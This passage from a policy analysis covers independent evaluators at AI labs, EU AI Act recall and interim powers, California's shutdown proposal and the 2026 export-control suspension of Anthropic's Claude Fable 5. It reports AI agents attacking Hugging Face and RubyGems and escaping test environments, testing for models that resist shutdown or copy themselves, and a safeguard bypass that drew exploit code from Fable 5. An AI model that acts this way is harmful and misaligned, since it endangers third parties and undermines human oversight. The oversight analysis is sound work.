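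Anthropic has come closer to its pledge than OpenAI. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. He also quotes a potentially important condition in Apollo's terms, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

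OpenAI describes this as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Even in this phase, the evaluators will work on questions that outsiders could not study before. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The search is to include failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.

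#### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's work on the speed of research at Anthropic, a separate project that began before the September pledge, gives an early idea of how redaction works in practice. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR examined internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier.

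METR's evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks.

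His argument has some force, because an evaluation could do harm if competitors learned from it how to accelerate. But readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. A regulator need not accept the same limits. The Commission, for example, can already demand the same access an employee has, so it could read the evidence in confidence and check whether the published conclusions follow from it.

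METR published a disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A developer and an informed outsider can look at the same data and disagree about whether a threshold has been reached, so a condition that takes effect at a threshold should specify who decides.

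#### Who pays, and who can say stop

METR is funded by donations and says on its website that it takes no payment for assessing risks, though it accepts free model access and computing credits from the developers. Transluce is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic directly pays Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

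Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that one client's fees may not sway it, but it still has a commercial relationship to protect. Goodfire's role at OpenAI is further from an independent check. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models.

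An unpaid evaluator can also be too close to the company. SE Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Evaluators without such ties are hard to find, because few people outside the developers understand these systems, and many of those who do used to work for one. Uuk proposes a compromise for evaluators appointed by the Commission. Until August 2028, they could come straight from industry as long as they cut their current ties. After that, any conflict of interest with a developer in the previous year would exclude them.

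Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues find the comparison incomplete. A bank that dislikes its supervisor's findings cannot stop paying the supervisor, who can escalate through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or force the bank to raise capital. The AI evaluators can look, warn and publish, but none of the companies has said who outside it could stop anything. They propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no developer pays its own evaluators, and that contracts give the evaluators power to halt a short list of actions.

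Evaluators may not need the power to halt anything if they report to a regulator that already has enforcement powers. Under Transluce's terms, the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator that made embedded evaluation a condition of approval could require a copy of the unredacted report and appoint the evaluators itself. It would then have the evaluators' inside knowledge and the power to act on it.

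### Staff and money

Regulators can delegate much of this work, but they need enough people to judge the quality of the results. The investigation into the Hugging Face attack shows how quickly the material can overwhelm a small team. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

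CAISSI, the American centre for testing models, has $10 million a year, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre in some disarray. Its new director left within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

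The tests are also becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They now have to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still book the right flight.

About 40 of the 140 staff at the AI Office in Brussels work on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, since some of the other 100 employees also deal with these models, but the office would probably still need several times its present safety staff. Placing a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, in each of seven companies would take 42 people.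 That is about as many as now work on safety, so nobody would be left to read the safety reports.

A small office can achieve more by inspecting at random. A developer that expects an unannounced inspection of its misuse logs has to keep them in order all year, even though the inspection takes only a few days. The regulator can also make it easy for employees, customers and competitors to report a suspected breach. Mozilla could see its downloads falling in 2011, and a regulator that had asked browser makers for quarterly figures would have had reason to check whether Microsoft's browser choice screen was missing from new computers.

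## Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model

If an inspection shows that a safeguard has failed, the regulator may have to limit or remove a model that people already use. The European Commission can do this for general-purpose models in the EU under Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act. The law gives the Commission wide discretion, but its power in practice depends heavily on who holds copies of the model.

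### What Article 93(1)(c) allows

In the European Commission's text of the article, the Commission may request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This power covers every general-purpose model, including those below the systemic-risk level.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that firms build on models. A withdrawal is meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is meant to get the system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definitions apply to models, a developer could comply with a recall by making a proper attempt, even if some copies survived.

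The European Commission's *Article 101* page shows that the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to three quarters of that amount.

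Article 101 of the Act sets a single ceiling for all four offences it lists, including giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. Some guides wrongly give a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for certain offences by model developers. INNOQ's *Penalties for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, for example, includes this tier in what it presents as the legal text, under the wrong article number. The 1% figure belongs to Article 99(5), which, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows, covers misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that assess high-risk AI systems.

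A rich developer might still find it profitable to refuse. For example, a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion might make €3 billion a year in profit from one model in the EU. The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, which six months of profit from the model would cover. A daily penalty would put steadier pressure on the company. However, Uuk pointed out in his comments on the draft procedural rules that both those rules and Article 101 mention periodic penalty payments without specifying when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. The final regulation did not specify this either.

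The developer can also challenge the Commission in court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the passage confirming that the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act. Under the EU treaties, bringing a case does not suspend the decision, so the developer would have to ask the judges for a suspension or keep the model off the market while the case continued.

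#### When a recall would be proportionate

Article 93(1)(c) has no trigger beyond "necessary and appropriate", so read literally it would let the Commission request a recall without testing the model.

A court is unlikely to accept a recall on such thin grounds, because the measure must also be proportionate. Suppose a model helps people write self-spreading malware, and European hospitals use the same model to summarise patients' notes. The Commission would have to answer three questions:

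- **Would withdrawal reduce the risk?** Removing the model from the EU market would not stop someone in another country from using it to attack a European hospital. A regional withdrawal is more useful when the model harms its own users, for example by giving them dangerous medical advice.
- **Would a milder measure be enough?** If the developer can switch off the programming tools, the Commission would struggle to justify removing the whole model.
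- **Is the benefit worth the disruption?** The hospitals may need time to replace the software, and rushing them could put patients at risk.

Article 93(1)(c) specifies no trigger for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, but proportionality roughly supplies one. The Commission needs evidence of a serious risk and a reason to believe that filters or narrower limits would not contain it. An evaluation is the most obvious way to get both, though the article doesn't mention one.

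### Interim measures

The European Commission has a separate emergency power under Article 5(3) of its Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may order interim measures before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the initial evidence points to a breach that it has not yet proved.

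The measures may include preventing a developer from putting a model on the market, which would create a standstill for that one model. The Commission may know about the model early enough to block its release, because the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. Developers can learn this during training.

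This power is narrower than Article 93(1)(c) in one respect, because a developer that has met all its duties cannot receive an interim order, however dangerous its model turns out to be. This may rarely matter for systemic-risk models, since their developers have a duty to mitigate the risks, and a dangerous model is some evidence that they have failed to do so.

#### The dispute over the draft

The power was already in the draft the Commission put out for consultation in March 2026. The wording in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* is almost identical to the final regulation's.

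In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked the Commission to delete the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It argued that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems. It added that an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it, might be unworkable for open-source models, and would come without a right to be heard. If the Commission kept the power, the association wanted it to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk.

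Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, strongly supported the power because failures in a model can spread quickly to other firms' products. He asked the Commission to state that the power also covers models already on the market. He called it arbitrary to allow interim measures only before proceedings open, since a serious danger may emerge during a long investigation.

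Neither side got the changes it wanted to the clause, but the Commission extended the minimum time for answering its preliminary findings in a fine case from 14 days to 21. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks.

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which weakens the complaint about hearings. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. But Article 5(3) sets no time limit on an interim measure, whereas the Digital Services Act requires each interim order to last for a specified period.

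#### Whether an implementing regulation can create this power

The Parliament and the member states passed the AI Act, which authorised the Commission to settle the detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission used that power to adopt Regulation 2026/1755 as an implementing act. In 2014 the Court of Justice held, in a dispute over the European employment network EURES, that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it.

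An order keeping a product off the market seems too significant to count as a procedural detail. When EU legislators wanted the Commission to have interim powers over online platforms, they wrote them into the Digital Services Act itself.

The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care*, a competition case from 1980. The court accepted that the Commission could order interim measures, even though the regulation then in force did not mention them, because a final decision might otherwise come too late to be effective. It required the measures to be urgent, temporary and open to challenge. The Commission could also argue that Article 93(1)(c) already allows it to keep a model off the market, and that Article 5(3) therefore only sets the procedure for doing so in an emergency.

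The Commission therefore has a respectable argument, but it might not win. Its position on penalties is also weak, because Article 101 doesn't list breaching an interim measure as an offence. An urgent request under Article 93(1)(c) would usually be safer, because it requires no infringement, prior dialogue is optional, and failing to comply clearly carries a fine.

### The Commission's warning of September 2026

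On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier about attacks by OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The same day, researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Cornelißen (2026) relays Regnier's remark from the news agency AFP in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, and says it was new for the Commission to raise recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

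No order appears to have followed by early December. Publicly, the Commission had only asked the companies questions by then. It could have made a request in private, but customers would probably have noticed if a leading model had disappeared from the European market.

A recall would also have been a poor response to many of these incidents. Agents that escaped from test environments were running inside the companies, so taking released models away from European customers would not have stopped them. The developers would have had to change how they ran their tests. Article 93(1)(c) does not cover such changes, so the Commission would need to rely on the duty to mitigate systemic risks instead.

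### What the measures mean for different models

The same legal measure has different effects depending on who runs the model.

| Measure | Model on the developer's servers | Model inside other firms' products | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restriction** | The developer blocks certain countries, customers or functions | Products lose some features, or their makers stop selling them in some places | The developer can limit new downloads, but existing copies keep all their functions |
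| **Withdrawal** | The developer accepts no new customers | Product makers stop selling products that contain the model | The developer removes the file from its own pages |
| **Recall** | The developer switches the model off for everyone | Product makers replace the model or delete it with an update | The developer asks people to delete their copies and cannot check whether they do |

The middle column is the hardest to plan for, because the developer may not know who the final users are. A software company that sells a program to hospitals has a contract with the developer, but the hospitals usually do not. If the program sends each question to the developer's servers, switching off the model also stops the program. If the software company holds its own copy of the model, the developer has to ask the company to act.

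Replacing the model may be slow as well. A product that counts as high-risk under the AI Act may need a new assessment if a different model changes how it works. The regulator may then have to choose between leaving a risky model in use and interrupting, for several months, a service that people need.

### How to withdraw a hosted model

A developer can quickly withdraw an update to a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering and prone to endorsing users' doubts and impulses. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

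That was a relatively easy case, because the old version was only days out of use and the problem was in OpenAI's own app. A regulator ordering the withdrawal of a major model would have to make sure that the developer did the following:

1. **List the versions.** Developers often offer several dated versions, a general name that points to the newest one, and copies that customers have trained further. An order that names only one version may leave the dangerous ability available under another name.
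2. **Contact the resellers.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. The developer has to close every route, or customers can simply move to a reseller.
3. **Identify critical customers.** A power company may need a different timetable from someone who uses the model to write birthday cards.
4. **Prepare a fallback model.** The developer has to test whether it has the same fault and whether there are enough processors to run it for everyone.
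5. **Set the notice period.** The developer tells customers when each function will stop and what will replace it.
6. **Check the result.** Testers send requests through every known route to confirm that the model no longer answers.

Customers can reduce their dependence on a model before they lose access to it. Cornelißen advises software developers to design their products so that they can change models by altering a setting rather than rebuilding. He recommends that project managers treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk and rehearse switching to another supplier or to a model on their own servers. He considers a recall unlikely but cites the American suspension of two Anthropic models in June as evidence that access can disappear suddenly.

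Some users depend on a model in ways that no contract records. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested that they preferred the older model's manner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A regulator that withdrew a model could face similar pressure, even if the replacement performed better in every test.

A longer notice period gives customers more time to replace a model, but it also leaves a dangerous model in use for longer. Anthropic usually gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. If misuse of a model's programming tools caused two serious attacks a day, the same notice would allow 120 more. The regulator could require the developer to switch off those tools immediately and give customers 60 days to replace the model's other functions, which would protect most customers from a sudden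 interruption.

### When a recall becomes a software update

When a car is recalled in the United States, the manufacturer nearly always repairs the defect and the owner keeps the car, though the law also lets the manufacturer replace the vehicle or refund the owner. Manufacturers can now make many repairs by sending new software to the car.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of Autosteer, a function that keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had been investigating whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out an update with more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver's attention. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could temporarily lose access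 to Autosteer.

When NHTSA closed its original investigation of Tesla in April 2024, it had identified 467 relevant crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In May, less than five months after Tesla began sending out the update, the agency told the company that it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had it.

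Those 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not how much it helped. To measure that, NHTSA would have needed the miles driven with Autosteer before and after the update, and a way to account for differences in roads and drivers. The original 467 crashes also spanned several years and came from a different review, so comparing crashes per month would not be fair.

Tesla also recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 because its experimental driving software could roll them slowly through stop signs. An update disabled that function. This remedy was easier to verify than a warning because a tester could check it at any stop sign, whereas a warning works only if it changes what drivers do.

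AI developers already repair models by adding filters or retraining them to refuse certain requests. A regulator can reasonably accept such a patch instead of a recall, because customers keep the service and the patch reaches every user of a hosted model at once. But accepting patches can also mean that recall, the regulator's most severe power, leads only to a minor software change.

The regulator should therefore require a test of the old and new versions on the same questions, and a comparison of serious incidents per million sessions before and after the change. Developers of hosted services can count sessions, so they can supply the denominator missing from NHTSA's crash figures. The patch should also be compulsory for users. If the patch fails the agreed test, the developer would have to restrict or withdraw the function. A developer might offer this arrangement as a binding commitment.

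### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Open weights are ordinary computer files. Someone can copy them to an unconnected machine, rename them, compress them or train them further, and they contain nothing that would let the developer locate the copies. A car manufacturer knows the identification number of every car it has built, but the publisher of a model may have only a download count, which excludes any copies that downloaders passed on to others.

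In 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but about a week after the announcement someone posted the weights publicly. Meta sent legal notices to websites that hosted or linked to them, but copies continued to circulate. Meta had at least restricted access at first, whereas a developer that deliberately publishes its weights has given everyone permission to copy them.

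A partial recall can still prevent accidents. Suppose people have downloaded a million copies of a model, then delete 99% of them. Accidents might fall by nearly 99%, because most ordinary users have switched to something else. But 10,000 copies remain, and people who want to misuse the model have the strongest reason to keep theirs, so the recall might barely reduce deliberate attacks.

The developer and the regulator can still take several steps:

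- **Remove the file from large hosting sites.** This makes it harder for casual users to find, though copies may remain on smaller sites and file-sharing networks.
- **Ask cloud companies to stop offering it.** This reaches people without powerful computers of their own. A company that rents out processors may not know which model a customer is running.
- **Warn known users and publish a corrected version.** Responsible firms have reason to switch, especially if the new version works just as well.
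- **Change the licence for later versions.** This has little effect on existing copies under licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants irrevocable rights.
- **Tell potential victims about the danger.** If the model can find a particular type of software flaw, companies can repair those flaws before attackers exploit them.

The last measure works even against people who refuse to delete the model, since it reduces the damage they can do. It is less useful against biological risks, where people can't install a repair quickly.

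The possibility that a recall will be only partial also affects the developer's legal duty. The Commission could fine a developer for leaving the file on its own website, but it would be difficult to show that the developer intentionally or negligently let unknown copies survive. A request that lists specific steps and deadlines, instead of ordering the developer to "recall the model", would help avoid a dispute over what the developer could have done. CCIA Europe is right that emergency measures against open-source models may be unworkable once the weights are out. But before publication the developer still has the only copies, so an interim measure could prevent the release completely.

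### California's proposal for emergency shutdowns

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency issued a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The report recommends authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, along with mandatory safety standards and independent testing during training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

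California's proposed emergency shutdowns would require an imminent threat of catastrophic harm or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarizes a story by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The developer would have the first responsibility for containing the danger. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state would step in if the company refused to act. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that it would also do so if the company were unable to act.

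Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. For example, they might disable a model's ability to act on other computers but still let it answer questions. Al Bayan reports that a full shutdown would be a last resort.

An order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to lift the order when the imminent danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

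| | EU request under Article 93(1)(c) | EU interim measure | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What officials must show** | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Urgency and initial evidence of an infringement | An imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control |
| **Effect of a court challenge** | None unless a judge suspends the measure | None unless a judge suspends the measure | None unless a judge grants an injunction |
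| **When it ends** | No date in the article | No date in the regulation | When the imminent danger has passed |

California's trigger is more specific than either European one, and it does not require the developer to have broken the law. The state's lawyers would still have to define how much evidence an order needs; UA.News uses the phrase "compelling evidence". A lower standard, such as a credible reason to expect a catastrophe, would let officials act sooner but lead to more mistaken shutdowns. The rule for ending an order could also be disputed, because the officials who issued the order would initially decide whether the danger had passed. If orders expired after 14 days unless renewed, those officials would have to review the evidence again.

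The proposal would require developers to draw up containment plans in advance with their cloud providers and demonstrate that they could stop a training run, disable agents and cut off access. Independent testers would check regularly that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Without this preparation, a regulator could discover during an emergency that nobody knew which reseller held a copy, and finding it would delay the response.

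Officials also need to hear about the danger early enough to act. The report recommends that developers disclose critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. It acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, so even a well-rehearsed plan would leave the problem of open weights largely unsolved.

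A state order may also cover too small an area to contain an emergency on the internet. Blocking a model for users in California would do little to stop someone in Nevada from using it to attack a California hospital. Requiring the developer to switch the model off everywhere would address that danger, but it would let one state interrupt a service used across the country and would probably lead to a legal fight over the limits of state power.

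California cannot yet issue such orders. The recommendations are not binding, and legislators could introduce bills only after returning to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor Gavin Newsom is about to leave office, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

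## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Five months before California proposed emergency shutdowns, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, three days after its release. The government had no law written for that purpose, so it used export controls, which normally limit what American companies may send abroad. The model returned 19 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and made several promises.

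| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Staged release, chosen by the company |
| 12 June, daytime | Officials ask Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5; it keeps the model running | Informal request |
| 12 June, evening | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models without a licence; Anthropic switches them off for everyone | Restriction that worked as a recall |
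| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again | Staged return |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Mitigation and commitments in exchange for access |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available to the public again | |

Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* confirms the dates of the order and its withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners doing defensive security work.

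### From a phone call to an order

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

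Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. In each account, a request came before the order and Anthropic left the model running.

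The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

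A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the release several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company went further in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. No official has confirmed this.

### How a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

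The order did not mention American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It also covered people who never logged in to Anthropic's own service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a foreign employee could reach the models through an employer's internal tools or programming software. To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff.

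In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but a company facing criminal penalties that evening had few safe alternatives.

The letter of 26 June was easier to obey because Lutnick attached a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5. Anthropic could check a customer against a list far more easily than it could check every user's passport. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 institutions. The letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

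### Why export law fits badly

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls. Without public consultation, it can privately notify a single company that the company needs a licence. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

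Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order went much further than the second provision suggests, since it covered citizens of every foreign country.

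A more basic problem is that using a model may not be an export. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

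Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect a model's answers and use them to train its own, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the export rules, a company that gives a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form has not exported it, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers may themselves be controlled information because they help people carry out cyberattacks. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

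No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore try the same argument again. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that companies now know it has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported.

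### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, but the company's own post does not. Anthropic's figure covers only that technique, and someone who keeps trying could still get through a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts.

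The settlement also burdened customers, because the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes those to the less capable Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This favourable verdict comes from Anthropic's summary, and CAISI does not appear to have published its own. If the summary is accurate, it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified a shutdown.

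The company also made four undertakings about its future work with the government.

| Undertaking | What officials can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Early access:** the government can test major new models and their safeguards before broad release | Whether they received the model, and when | Anthropic promises no minimum period and covers only models that "materially advance" capabilities relevant to national security |
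| **Information sharing:** Anthropic reports significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and shares the safeguards it builds in response | Whether the new safeguards work, and whether outside researchers have found bypasses that Anthropic did not report | Anthropic judges what is significant |
| **Joint research:** it provides dedicated teams and computing power | How many people and how much computing they get | It names no amounts |
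| **A common standard:** it works with the government and competitors on shared, voluntary security tests | Whether a standard appears | It sets no date, and competitors may not join |

None of the four undertakings is binding in the way a consent order is, but Lutnick's letter of 30 June gives some of them indirect force. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments in the letter: to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. These overlap with the undertakings on information sharing and a common standard, and perhaps with the one on early access, but not clearly with the one on joint research.

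Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic "should fail to adhere to its commitments" or if circumstances changed. Bringing it back would be far too severe a penalty for a late report about one minor bypass, but the letter, as reported, contains no lesser penalty. The requirement also depends on the same untested reading of export law.

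### Two readings of the Amazon report

From the government's perspective, the case for acting quickly was strong. Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. The public now had a product built on a model of the same class, someone had bypassed its safeguards, and the company would neither fix the problem nor pause access. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. Waiting for a full evaluation would have given other people time to find the same technique.

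Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

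This evidence is limited because one of the parties ran the comparison with other models itself, and Moussouris received the report from Anthropic. But the government has published no evidence to the contrary. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but he did not release one.

Even if Anthropic's tests are right, they do not fully answer the government's concern. Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, while a weaker model that finds the same flaws has no stronger abilities for an attacker to reach next. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The dispute was therefore about whether the bypass opened a route to Mythos 5's full abilities. Anthropic says it did not, and that nobody had found a universal bypass,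 one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it is unclear what officials thought an attacker might obtain with more effort.

The two sides also had no common measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
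- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could learn it.

Anthropic says it will begin mitigating the worst cases as soon as it confirms their severity. The draft does not yet specify what score would justify withdrawing a model, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

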